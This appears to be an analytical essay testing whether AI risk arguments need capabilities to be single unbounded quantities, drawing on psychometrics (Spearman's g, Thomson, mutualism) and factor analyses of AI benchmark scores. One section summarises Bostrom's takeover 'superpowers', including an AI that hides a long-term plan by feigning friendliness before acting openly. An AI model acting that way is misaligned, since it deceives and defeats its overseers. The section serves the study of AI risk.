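# Whether capability traits in AI risk arguments behave like unbounded scalars

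## The risk argument and the five premises it needs

Several well-known arguments for danger from advanced AI rest on the assumption that a machine could have far more of some human ability, such as intelligence, persuasion, deception or strategic planning, than people do. With enough of that ability, the argument goes, the machine could talk, trick or plan its way past any human safeguard. Psychologists have disputed for about a century whether abilities come in amounts that can grow like this. The question is newer in the study of AI systems.

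Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave a short example in a post on October 25, 2023. He expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence, and thought this might have some very strange results. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reprints the post beside one from October 2026 in which Elon Musk predicted that many people, possibly including himself, would succumb to super-persuasive machines.

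In 2026 François Chollet, an AI researcher who built a widely used puzzle test of machine reasoning, objected to thinking of intelligence as "some kind of unbounded scalar stat, like height", a view that often underlies such forecasts, and to talk of future AI with an IQ of 10,000. Chollet treats intelligence as a ratio with an upper limit and thinks people may already be close to it. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell quotes Chollet's post and agrees that intelligence is nothing like height, but disputes that people are near the limit in any general sense.

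Altman and Chollet could both be right. A superhuman persuader only has to be better than the best human persuader, by any margin, and Altman's forecast treats persuasion and general intelligence as separable, since it expects one to arrive before the other. The term "unbounded scalar" also combines the claim that a trait can be measured on a single scale with the claim that it has no upper limit. The first can be true without the second, as it is for human height.

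### Scores, traits and scales

A test score records how a person or system did on particular tasks on a particular occasion. A trait is a lasting property that an observer infers from such performances and uses to predict others. If a chatbot changes the minds of six out of ten students in an experiment, that result is a score. Calling the chatbot persuasive is an inference, and it implies a prediction about the next audience. In 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test", and called this a narrow definition but the only starting point for a rigorous discussion. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, discusses Boring's remark and complains that nobody has since justified the assumption that intelligence comes in quantities. Brock finds that assumption in Altman's essay *Three Observations*.

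A scalar is a quantity that one number describes completely, and an unbounded scalar is one with no maximum. Mass is a scalar, but wind is not, because it has a direction as well as a speed. Any two things can be ranked on a scalar. But if one AI system bargains better and another lies better, we can't say which has more "social skill" until we decide how much each ability counts, and a different weighting may reverse the order.

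AI researchers mostly measure ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare many systems. Most benchmarks have a top mark, and results flatten as systems approach it, which is one kind of saturation. Chollet designed the benchmark ARC-AGI-1, a set of small visual puzzles, as a very basic test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations. In 2024, scores on it rose from 5% to 87.5%, according to Willison's weblog. Later systems could add at most 12.5 points, however much their ability improved. A flat curve near 100% reflects the test's limit and doesn't show whether the underlying ability has stopped growing.

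### Three versions of the argument

The classic version of the argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1964) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

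Good also estimated the cost and value of such a machine. A machine with only human intellect would be a poor investment, Good argued, since people can already produce more people, but it was fairly probable that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. Someone had estimated the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at 100,000 million pounds or more. Good suggested that the machine would be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, but noted that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that its value could be negative.

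Half a century later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a book on the subject, *Superintelligence* (2014). It starts by comparing humans with other animals. Other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, but a "modest advantage in general intelligence" gave people language, technology and complex societies, and the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. If machines surpassed people in general intelligence, the fate of humans could likewise depend more on machines than on humans.

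*Superintelligence 8*, a LessWrong reading guide to a later chapter of Bostrom's book, lists six "superpowers" that would matter most to an AI trying to take control: intelligence amplification (an AI making itself more intelligent), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI would not have to begin with all six, because one that was very good at AI research could build the social skills it lacked, work out a long-term plan while pretending to be friendly, and then act on the plan openly. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization, a much stricter standard than Altman's "superhuman".

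In 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a blunter version of the argument, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) acknowledges that it is hard to imagine what AI will be capable of in a few years, but says Yudkowsky and Soares consider one prediction easy: if someone builds superhuman AI, people will lose control of it by default.

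Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence by two kinds of work, predicting the world and steering it. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on their book's website, describes how to measure prediction by scoring a forecaster on the logarithm of the probability it gave to what turned out to be true. With logarithms to base two, a forecaster who gave the true outcome 25% gets −2, one who gave it 50% gets −1, and one who was certain of it gets 0. This score is well defined, and its maximum is 0. On tosses of a fair coin, no forecaster, however intelligent, can expect to average better than −1. A machine can therefore outdo people at prediction only on questions where people score below the best achievable average. Steering needs a separate measure.

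### The five premises

Suppose that a company's chatbot scores 60 on a test of persuasion and its successor scores 70, and that someone concludes that a later model, at 200, could talk any guard into opening any door. For that to follow, five things have to be true:

1. The trait is one quantity, so that 60, 70 and 200 are amounts of the same thing.
2. The trait holds across situations, from volunteers in an experiment to a guard on duty.
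3. Its scale supports projection, so that the step from 60 to 70 is a guide to levels that nobody has observed.
4. There is large headroom above humans, meaning a wide distance between the best human performance and the best possible one.
5. More of the trait brings proportionately more effect in the world.

Any of these premises can fail while the others hold. If the guard has no key, the door stays shut even if the chatbot is everything its makers feared. The premises also don't require an unbounded trait. An ability may well have a maximum, but this doesn't defeat the argument as long as the maximum is far enough above human ability.

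Few authors need all five premises. Good doesn't need capability to be a single quantity, because his definition compares machines with people one activity at a time, and a machine that is ahead in every activity is ahead under any weighting of them. But the definition assumes breadth from the start, so a machine that failed at some intellectual activity would not count as ultraintelligent. The rest of Good's argument depends mostly on headroom, because a chain of machines, each better than the last, may not go far. If the first redesign brings a gain of one unit and each later one brings half the previous gain, the total never exceeds two units (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). Good's guess about double the money is in effect a guess that crossing the range just above the human level is cheap.

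According to a blog summary, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies – Chapter 6* (2020), Bostrom imagines an AI with an IQ of 6,455 and warns that it might consist of special-purpose algorithms that answer test questions with "superhuman efficiency but not much else". Chollet makes the same complaint about "10,000 IQ", yet Bostrom is the author critics most often accuse of treating intelligence as an unbounded scalar. Bostrom's book also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, whose advantages lie in speed, in the number of minds working together and in the quality of thought.

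Yet when Bostrom models how fast an AI might improve itself, intelligence becomes one variable in a differential equation. In the simplest self-improving case the rate of growth is proportional to the level already reached:

dI/dt = kI, which gives I(t) = I₀e^(kt)

Here I is intelligence, I₀ its starting level, t time and k a constant. The result is exponential growth. For this to mean anything, intelligence has to be a single quantity with the right kind of scale. The same succession of machines, measured by the logarithm of I, would form a straight line instead of an explosive curve. The machines would be just as capable, but no one could judge from the shape of the curve how dangerous they were.

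How broad the ability has to be also varies within Bostrom's book. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), who argue against linear models of intelligence in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, quote Bostrom's view that the profound issues arise only with machines general enough "to substitute for humans across the board". The chapter on superpowers requires less breadth, since a lopsided set of skills might be enough to start with.

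Yudkowsky and Soares's definition is broad, because a mind could predict and steer in any field. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that this merges understanding with acting. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and an app can predict a commute without clearing the traffic. The objection has some force against treating evidence that a system predicts well as evidence that it steers well, and the risk argument depends mostly on steering.

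None of these authors bases the case on projecting a measured trend. Bostrom writes that it "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises", and Yudkowsky and Soares's easy call predicts an outcome without relying on a forecast of scores. Even Altman's post requires only that some things arrive before others. The projection premise is an addition to the classic texts, introduced when people extrapolate from test results to predict a danger, as is fairly common in discussion of AI.

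All of them need the ability to have large effects. An argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, lists as a separate premise that a superintelligence would have the cognitive and physical means to take control of any resource on earth, including people. Bostrom supports this mainly with the single example of humans. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the LessWrong guide, replies that a much larger increase in brain size and complexity happened before humans appeared and brought no such power. The difference between a supercomputer and people might be like the difference between an elephant and a mouse. Good had touched on the same difficulty in an aside about whales, which by one estimate have about three times as many neurons as people, and wondered whether some of them were ultraintelligent.

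Davis's point weakens the premise of proportionate effect more than the claim of danger. The human record looks more like a threshold, since a long increase in brains had little effect before a small further increase had a large one. If there is another threshold above human level, a risk argument can rely on it without claiming that effects are proportionate, but the earlier levels would not show where it lies. A review on Lawfare accordingly lists as an open question whether a misaligned AI, one with goals its makers did not intend, would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

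### Early objections

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of WIRED, challenged most of the premises at once. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) compares the usual picture of intelligence to a sound level in decibels, with small animals at the quiet end, geniuses further up and machines eventually far above them. Kelly argues that if such a scale existed, scientists could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus on it, but they have no measure that does so. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns but is less intelligent in other respects. This challenges the one-quantity premise. Kelly adds that human minds are specialised too, and that every design trades one strength for another, so no mind could excel at everything. That counts against a trait that holds across situations.

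Kelly questions the headroom premise by asking what evidence there is that the limit of intelligence is not already at the human level, or slightly above it. The question is fair, but the argument behind it is weak. Kelly reasons that intelligence must be finite because no known physical dimension is infinite, yet a finite limit could still be far above the human level.

The essay is stronger on the effects of intelligence. Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and experiments on living cells can't run faster than the cells' own processes. An AI could speed up science a good deal and still have to wait for results. How much this matters for risk depends on how the AI would cause harm, since social manipulation and hacking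 don't require such experiments.

In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, James Fodor (2018) makes a narrower and more careful objection, arguing that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three senses: the ability to do most or all human cognitive tasks, a measurable quantity along one dimension, and skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. On Fodor's reading, Bostrom uses the first sense to argue that an AI that surpasses people will be better at building AI, since building AI is a human cognitive task. Exponential self-improvement requires the second sense, a quantity that can appear in an equation. The superpowers Bostrom attributes to the AI require the first sense again. But when Bostrom argues that such a machine might pursue an absurd goal, like filling the universe with paperclips, intelligence means only planning skill, since a mind with the full range of human abilities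 would presumably also reflect on its goals. Fodor concludes that no single sense makes every step likely.

The charge falls on the one-quantity premise, and on the assumption that skill of one kind brings skill of the others. A commenter under the essay answered that the single quantity is a red herring, because an AI could improve itself in several variables at once. The mathematics supports the commenter up to a point. Take two abilities, x and y, and let each speed up the growth of the other:

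dx/dt = ay and dy/dt = bx

If a and b are both positive, x and y eventually grow exponentially at the same rate, √(ab), and the ratio between them approaches a constant. This result does not require a single underlying quantity. If b is zero, however, y stays constant and x grows only linearly. Fodor is therefore right that Bostrom's equation assumes something the book does not establish, but wrong to think that the explosion requires a single variable. It requires that improvements in each ability speed up improvement in the others strongly enough, and whether they do has to be measured.

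The oldest of these objections is a parody, the economist Robin Hanson's 2011 blog post *The Betterness Explosion*. It imagines someone who discovers a general theory of "betterness", uses it to become better at everything, including improving the theory, and soon makes the world enormously better. Nobody worries about this, because people do not think that health, wealth, good looks and a tidy desk have a common basis that a theorist could discover. Hanson suggested that "intelligence" may be a similar word, meaning only that someone is better at mental things. The parody is aimed at the one-quantity premise, and it works only if mental abilities are as loosely related as the things that make a life better. There is some reason to doubt that they are, since people who do well on one sort of mental test tend to do well on the others.

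## Whether human ability is one quantity

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), the British psychologist Charles Spearman compared the pupils of a preparatory school on four school subjects, musical ability, and how well they could tell two nearly identical tones apart. Every pair of measures correlated positively, meaning that pupils who did well on one tended to do well on the other. Correlations range from −1 to 1. At 1, a pupil's standing on one measure predicts their standing on the other exactly, and at 0 it doesn't help predict it. Spearman's correlations ran from 0.40, between music and telling tones apart, to 0.83, between classics and French.

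Across a wide range of test batteries and populations, psychologists have found that people who score well on one cognitive test tend to score well on others. They call this pattern the positive manifold. Hardly anyone disputes that it exists, but researchers disagree about what causes it, and whether the cause is a single quantity that people have more or less of.

### How a general factor comes out of the correlations

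Four of Spearman's measures are enough to show the method:

| | Classics | French | Mathematics | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | – | 0.51 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | – |

Suppose that one unseen quantity, g, accounts for all of these numbers. Each measure then has a "loading", which is its correlation with g, and the correlation between two measures is the product of their loadings. To find the loading of classics, multiply its correlations with mathematics and music, and divide by the correlation between those two:

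(0.70 × 0.63) / 0.51 = 0.86

The loadings of mathematics and music cancel out, so 0.86 is the square of the classics loading, which is therefore 0.93. The same step gives 0.75 for mathematics and 0.68 for music. Three positive correlations nearly always allow a solution like this, so the test is whether a fourth measure fits. French needs a loading of 0.89 to match its correlation with classics. It should then correlate at 0.67 with mathematics and 0.60 with music, and Spearman observed 0.67 and 0.57. Modern factor analysis extends this method to dozens of tests by finding the loadings that best fit all the correlations together.

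Variance measures how widely people's scores spread, and the square of a loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor "explains". Here g explains 86% of the variance in classics, 80% in French, 57% in mathematics and 46% in music, an average of 67%. In ordinary batteries of intelligence tests, g typically explains 40 to 60%, according to Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. A figure of 50% describes differences among people, so it doesn't mean that half of anyone's ability is general. The remaining differences come from narrower abilities and measurement error.

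Spearman made the much stronger claim that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate only because they all draw on a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The phrase "or group of Functions" is compatible with most of what his critics later argued. Using data from a village school, he estimated how closely general intelligence corresponded to general sharpness of the senses. After a correction for measurement error, the correlation was 1.01, slightly above the possible maximum of 1, and averaging this with other estimates gave 1.00. Spearman also found narrower abilities. For example, what two Latin exercises had in common overlapped by only 74% with what two French exercises had in common. Later researchers accommodated such results in a hierarchy, with g at the top, broad abilities such as verbal and spatial ability in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom.

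*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which looks for a similar factor in AI models' scores, distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical regularity, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes it. The evidence for psychometric g is strong. General factors from independently built test batteries correlate with each other at above 0.95, and g predicts success in education and at work. But extracting a factor can't establish that psychological g exists. One common method computes a principal component, the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance. Borsboom (2006) points out that test scores determine a principal component much as the items on a bill determine its total, and the total doesn't cause the items. Kovacs and Conway (2019) similarly regard IQ as an index that summarizes specific abilities rather than causing them.

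### Three explanations of the same correlations

**One underlying cause.** Spearman thought that people differ in a kind of mental energy. Arthur Jensen, the best-known later defender of g, looked for the cause in the speed or efficiency of the brain. On this account, every mental task draws on the same resource, and the tasks that draw on it most heavily correlate most with one another. If this account is right, the one-quantity premise is literally true of people. Researchers have tried to identify the resource with reaction time, the speed of nerve conduction and the brain's use of glucose, among other things. Each is related to test scores, but *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, a 2006 paper by van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, reviewed the search and reported that none was generally accepted as the single cause.

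**Overlapping processes.** Godfrey Thomson showed with dice that Spearman's pattern could arise without a general factor. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (Thomson, 1916), ten imaginary tests each have a score that is the total of a set of dice. Some dice count towards several tests, but none counts towards more than five of the ten. If two tests use m and n dice and have s in common, their scores correlate at

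r = s / √(mn)

so two tests of 20 and 21 dice that share five correlate at 0.24. Thomson and his students threw 5,220 dice to imitate a class of 36 boys, and the results passed Spearman's own criterion for a general factor. Thomson warned against concluding that general ability was a fiction. Spearman's calculations simply could not tell it apart from overlap.

Thomson then suggested that the mind contains a great many elementary "bonds" and that each test draws on a random sample of them. If one test draws on a proportion p of the bonds and another on a proportion q, the expected correlation between the tests is √(pq). That is the product of two loadings, √p and √q, exactly as if there were one cause. *Measuring mental capacity* shows how to fit the bonds model to test scores and finds it statistically indistinguishable from the one-cause model, although the two give very different accounts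 of the brain.

*A gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) defends Spearman against these objections. It argues that if any bond can help with any test, each bond is already a small piece of general ability, and Thomson has only divided g into pieces. This is a good reply to Thomson's later model but a poor one to his earlier dice model, in which every die was useless for at least half the tests. It does show that ability can be one quantity even if tests draw on overlapping sets of bonds. In a recent version of the bonds model, a person's mental capacity depends on the total number of bonds, which is a single quantity.

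Thomson never said what the bonds were. Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory tries to, giving a central place to "executive attention", the processes that keep a goal in mind and suppress distractions. Many tests draw on these processes, while verbal or spatial processes serve fewer tests. To solve a verbal problem, a person has to succeed at both parts of it, so the chances multiply:

P(correct) = P(attention part) × P(verbal part)

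Suppose a problem has an attention part and a verbal part, and solving it requires getting both right. Someone with a 50% chance on the attention part and an independent 90% chance on the verbal part would solve 45% of such problems. Perfect verbal ability would raise this only to 50%.

Conway and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 200 independent processes each and gave them nine tests. A model with a general factor fitted the scores well in all 200 runs, though the simulation contained no general ability. The theory predicts that several distinct attention processes each contribute to g, but in three data sets from earlier studies, only one of the measured executive functions contributed independently. Conway and colleagues attribute this largely to those studies' methods. *Getting Spearman off the skyhook*, a reply to the theory, proposes as a compromise that g may be a composite of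 many things in the brain and still behave as a single trait in psychology.

**Abilities that help each other grow.** Van der Maas and colleagues start from an analogy with lakes. Suppose that in some district the lakes with the clearest water also have the most plants and fish. A biologist would not need to assume a hidden quantity of lake quality, because the parts of an ecosystem support one another. Children's abilities may do the same. Better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, and better strategies let the child use memory more efficiently. The model is

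dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

where xᵢ is the level of ability i, aᵢ sets how fast it grows, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone, and Mᵢⱼ is the help it gets from ability j.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities. When the abilities had independent limits and did not boost each other's growth, their final levels hardly correlated. When the limits correlated at 0.5, as they would with a common cause, the abilities correlated at about 0.5 and a single factor fitted them. When the limits were independent but the abilities boosted each other slightly, with every M set at 0.05, the correlations were again about 0.5 and a single factor again fitted. In this last case, two people with the same g need not have the same amount of any underlying quantity, because one person may score highly because of an exceptional memory, another because of a gift for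 language, and a third because nothing holds them back.

If abilities become linked as they grow, as this theory holds, the general factor should get stronger during childhood. A later study, *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory*, examined data from 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90 and found only a weak increase up to about age ten, most or all of which could come from differences in the number of subtests. This counts only somewhat against the theory, because if abilities strengthen each other slightly more, van der Maas and colleagues' model produces a general factor very early in development, and its strength then stays about the same.

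### Raising one ability alone

The three explanations predict the same correlations, but different results when someone improves one ability and leaves everything else alone. Suppose verbal and spatial ability correlate at 0.5, and a student takes a course that improves only verbal ability.

If two abilities share one underlying cause, each could have a loading of 0.71 on it, which would give a correlation of about 0.5 (0.71 × 0.71). A course that doesn't affect the cause won't affect spatial ability either. If the course did raise the cause by one standard deviation, both abilities would rise by 0.71 of a standard deviation.

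Verbal and spatial ability might each use 20 equally important processes and share ten of them. A course that strengthened the ten shared processes would improve both abilities equally, while one that strengthened the ten purely verbal processes would do nothing for spatial ability. Whether a course that improves verbal ability also improves spatial ability therefore depends on which processes it strengthens, and we can't tell that from the 0.5 correlation between the two abilities.

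In van der Maas and colleagues' model, abilities help each other grow, so a gain in one also raises the others, but by much less. The abilities settle at x = (I − M)⁻¹K, where I is the identity matrix, M contains the strengths of the help between abilities, and K contains each ability's limit. With 16 abilities and every strength in M set to 0.05, raising one ability's limit by one unit raises that ability by 1.14 units and each of the others by 0.19, a sixth as much.

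An experiment could in principle distinguish these cases, but more correlational data could not. Even a very high loading on g is a poor guide to whether training an ability will improve others. Van der Maas and colleagues ran their model once with an ability that strongly influenced all the others, and once with an ability that all the others strongly influenced. In both runs that ability had the highest loading on g. They suggest that this may be why training memory or mental speed need not raise general intelligence, although both correlate highly with it. The same caution applies to any forecast that a machine trained to be superb at one thing will also become superb at others.

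If all 16 abilities have equal limits, mutual help at M = 0.05 raises each to four times the level it would reach alone, and at M = 0.065 to forty times. Above M = 1/15, or about 0.067, the abilities grow without bound, which van der Maas and colleagues rule out as unrealistic for people. The simple equations used to answer Fodor's objection to Bostrom, in which two abilities speed up each other's growth, contain no limits K, so they produce unbounded growth however weak the links are. Once each ability has a limit, growth is unbounded only if the links are strong enough.

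### Differences between people and change within one person

Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but a typist who speeds up usually makes more. How one person will change therefore can't be inferred from differences between people, or vice versa. Spearman's correlations describe differences between people, so a projection of what a mind will be able to do as it improves doesn't follow from them.

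In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued that a factor such as g may be a real cause of differences between people, but that the factor model does not apply to the individual person. To claim that g produces a particular person's answers, one needs a model of the processes in that person.

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that if such a factor is a cause at all, it must be a cause within each person. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credits Weinberger's argument with clarifying the issue and spelling out the strong assumptions behind the usual models. The objection therefore does little to support projections from g, because there still needs to be evidence that g is a cause within individuals.

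Peter Molenaar gave the distinction a more general form in 2004. The pattern of differences between people matches the pattern of variation over time within each of them only if everyone follows the same process and that process stays the same over time. Growing children don't meet the second condition. *Day-to-day variability in cognition & affect* (2015), which draws on Molenaar, also cites a finding that people differ reliably in how their motivation and working memory vary together, which goes against the first condition.

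Schmiedek et al. (2020) directly compared variation within people to variation between people by having 101 young adults do nine cognitive tasks on 100 occasions over six months. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, they report that the pattern of a single person's ups and downs varied from person to person and differed greatly from the usual pattern of differences between people. However, working memory contributed the largest share of common variance in both cases.

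This is good evidence that the one pattern can't stand in for the other, but it doesn't settle how abilities develop. In an earlier analysis of 100 daily sessions with younger and older adults, Schmiedek et al. (2013) found that systematic differences between days were reliable but small, and that most of the fluctuation happened over shorter periods. Someone's abilities could vary independently from day to day and still rise together over ten years of schooling. Studies of that kind of growth would be more relevant to projection.

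### Whether abilities come apart among the most able

Spearman came to think that the correlations between tests vary with ability, contrary to the assumption so far. In 1927 he appealed to a law of diminishing returns, under which g matters less among able people. Process overlap theory predicts the same. The attention part of every test limits people with weak executive attention, so their scores correlate. For people who almost always manage that part, success depends on the specific skill each test requires, so their scores correlate less.

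If the general factor weakens as ability rises, projections have a problem, because general ability would be a worse guide to specific abilities at the high levels they concern. The evidence for this effect is mixed. In a 2006 review, van der Maas and colleagues cite studies that found a stronger general factor in groups with low IQs, but conclude that the effect has not appeared consistently. Evidence for the related idea that abilities separate with age is also mixed. A 1970 review of more than 50 studies found some in which abilities separated, some in which they drew together, and many with no pattern. John Carroll later reanalyzed 12 data sets and nearly always found the same number of factors at every age.

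One difficulty is that correlations fall in any select group, even if nothing about the abilities has changed. Take two tests with loadings of 0.8 each, which therefore correlate at 0.64. Now pick a group of able people among whom g varies only half as much as in the whole population. The variance that g contributes to each test drops from 0.64 to 0.16, while the specific variance stays at 0.36, so the correlation becomes

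0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36) = 0.31

When a test is easy, able people's scores bunch near full marks, and this lack of variation weakens the test's correlation with other tests among them. A correlation of 0.31 among high scorers and 0.64 among everyone else therefore does not by itself show that abilities work differently in high scorers.

### From general to specific ability at the extremes

Even if abilities stay correlated at the highest levels, the people with the most general ability are usually not the best at any particular thing. Spearman described an example in 1904. Musical talent correlated with every school subject, but the school's best musician was "far from standing high intellectually". Spearman explained that a correlation measures a tendency and allows exceptions.

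Suppose that a specific ability correlates at 0.8 with the general factor, with both following the usual bell curve, and measure both in standard deviations from the average. For a person at z on the general factor,

expected specific ability = 0.8 × z

spread around it = √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6

Someone 4 standard deviations above the mean on the general factor, a level about 32 people in a million exceed, is expected to be 3.2 standard deviations above the mean on the specific ability, with a residual standard deviation of 0.6. This person has about a 9% chance of also reaching 4 on the specific ability. On an IQ scale with 15 points to a standard deviation, the general score would be 160 and the expected specific score 148, assuming that equal steps in IQ mean equal steps in ability.

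A correlation of 0.8 is generous, because a factor that explains 40 to 60% of the variance implies typical loadings of 0.63 to 0.77. Those loadings would put the expected specific ability between 2.5 and 3.1. The shortfall is even larger when predicting one specific ability from another. If both have loadings of 0.8, they correlate at 0.64, so someone at 4 on the first (one person in 30,000) is expected to be at only 2.6 on the second (about one in 200).

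This doesn't rule out a machine that is superhuman at everything, but it raises the general level the machine would need. Among eight billion people, the best person at any one ability should be about 6.3 standard deviations above average. A machine that matched the highest human level of *general* ability would be expected to reach only 5.0 on that specific ability, with about a 2% chance of matching the best human specialist. For its expected level to match the specialist's, it would need a general level of 7.9, or 15.8 if the ability had a loading of only 0.4. Beyond that, its expected level on the ability would fall further below its general level but would still exceed every human's.

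Projecting a machine's skill at something like persuasion from its general ability requires a loading, which is a measure of how strongly that skill correlates with general ability. Intelligence batteries do not usually test persuasion or deception, and psychologists have long disputed whether even honesty is consistent across situations. The projection also extends a straight line, fitted to people mostly within 2 or 3 standard deviations of the average, to levels no one has reached. Finally, it assumes that the machine's abilities are related to one another as people's are, although the machine did not acquire them through human development.

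## Whether AI capability is one quantity

Researchers have looked for a general factor in AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) compared 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Every pair of tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people, and a general factor explained about 66% of the variance.

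Models' scores correlate more strongly than people's partly because of the tests. A model can answer 10,000 questions without tiring, so its scores contain less measurement error, and error lowers correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The 12 tests were also less varied because none measured spatial ability, and similar tests correlate more strongly. But even the verbal tests in a standard human battery correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60. A single factor also fitted the models' scores poorly, so Ilić and Gignac had to add a second factor, for knowledge and reading, and some extra links between nearly identical tests.

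Newer models show a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) started with 421 versions of recent models, some of which differ only in their effort setting. Among the 96 versions with results for all twelve benchmarks, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. Benchmarks of different kinds agreed nearly as well (0.68) as benchmarks of the same kind (0.79).

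These batteries consist almost entirely of exam questions, coding problems, puzzles and computer tasks, so they give no direct evidence on whether persuasion or deception rises with the abilities they test.

### Why unrelated abilities can rise together

Newer AI models usually do better than older ones at almost everything, because they have more compute (computing power spent on training), more data and better training methods. Scores on different tasks can therefore rise together across models of different ages, much as children aged five to fifteen with bigger feet know more words because both feet and vocabularies grow with age. Epoch AI warns about this in its own figures, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

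The effect can be very large. Suppose that ten skills have nothing to do with one another, so that among models released on the same day, a model's score on one skill is no guide to its score on another. Scores on each skill vary by 5 points (one standard deviation) among such models, and rise by 20 points a year. Now collect models released evenly over two years. Release date alone spreads the scores by 11.5 points, and the correlation between any two skills is

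11.5² / (11.5² + 5²) = 0.84

The first principal component of the ten skills would explain 86% of the variance, more than in most of the real studies. If all the models had come out within three months of one another, it would explain 17%, not far above the minimum of 10%.

Overlapping training data can also make unrelated abilities improve together. Developers train most language models on much of the same internet text, and a model that has learned from more of it will know more law and more medicine, even if knowing law doesn't help with medicine. Developers also try to improve scores on known tests. Google released Gemini 3 with a table that showed it leading on nineteen benchmarks, and a company that wants to lead on that many has a reason to improve all the abilities they test, whether or not those abilities are related.

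Compute is a common input to AI abilities, as schooling is to children's abilities. This supports a forecast that AI abilities will rise together for as long as developers keep using compute to improve all of them. But sharing an input doesn't make the abilities amounts of one thing. If a developer used the next year's compute only to improve coding, the resulting model might be better at coding and at little else.

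### Subtracting size and date

Several researchers have tried to remove these influences. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is mostly a stand-in for model size, meaning the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in the model. People have no equivalent of model size, so psychometric methods don't account for it. When Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores, the dominant factor disappeared. A simpler method, subtracting the score predicted by a model's size from its actual score, lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. The average correlation in people is about the same, though the tests were different.

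Developers of the most advanced models rarely publish their size, so other researchers have used release dates instead. Krakauer removed a linear time trend from each benchmark's scores. For the 19 models with scores on five core benchmarks, this lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, and all ten pairs of benchmarks still correlated positively. Zhu found that release date accounted for half of the variation in the first factor, and that removing its effect lowered the factor's share by 14.9 points.

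Release date therefore explains some of the pattern, but a strong first factor remains after controlling for it. This is better evidence for something general than the raw figures are. It isn't evidence for one underlying ability, because companies often release a large and a small version of a model together, and the large one does better at nearly everything. Compute explained little beyond release date in Zhu's analysis, but training compute is public for only some of the models.

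### Krakauer's rise and fall

In April 2026, Krakauer claimed that the general factor in AI had strengthened and then weakened. The data covered 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, and 14 benchmarks, with 42% of the possible scores available. Krakauer divided the models into four periods and computed the first component in each from four benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding.

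| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

According to Krakauer, the factor peaked while every laboratory followed the same recipe of larger models and more text, so that models differed mainly in how far along they were. It fell when laboratories began to specialise, most sharply with reasoning models, which work through a long chain of steps before they answer. The ability to search deeply for a solution then became less correlated with broad recall.

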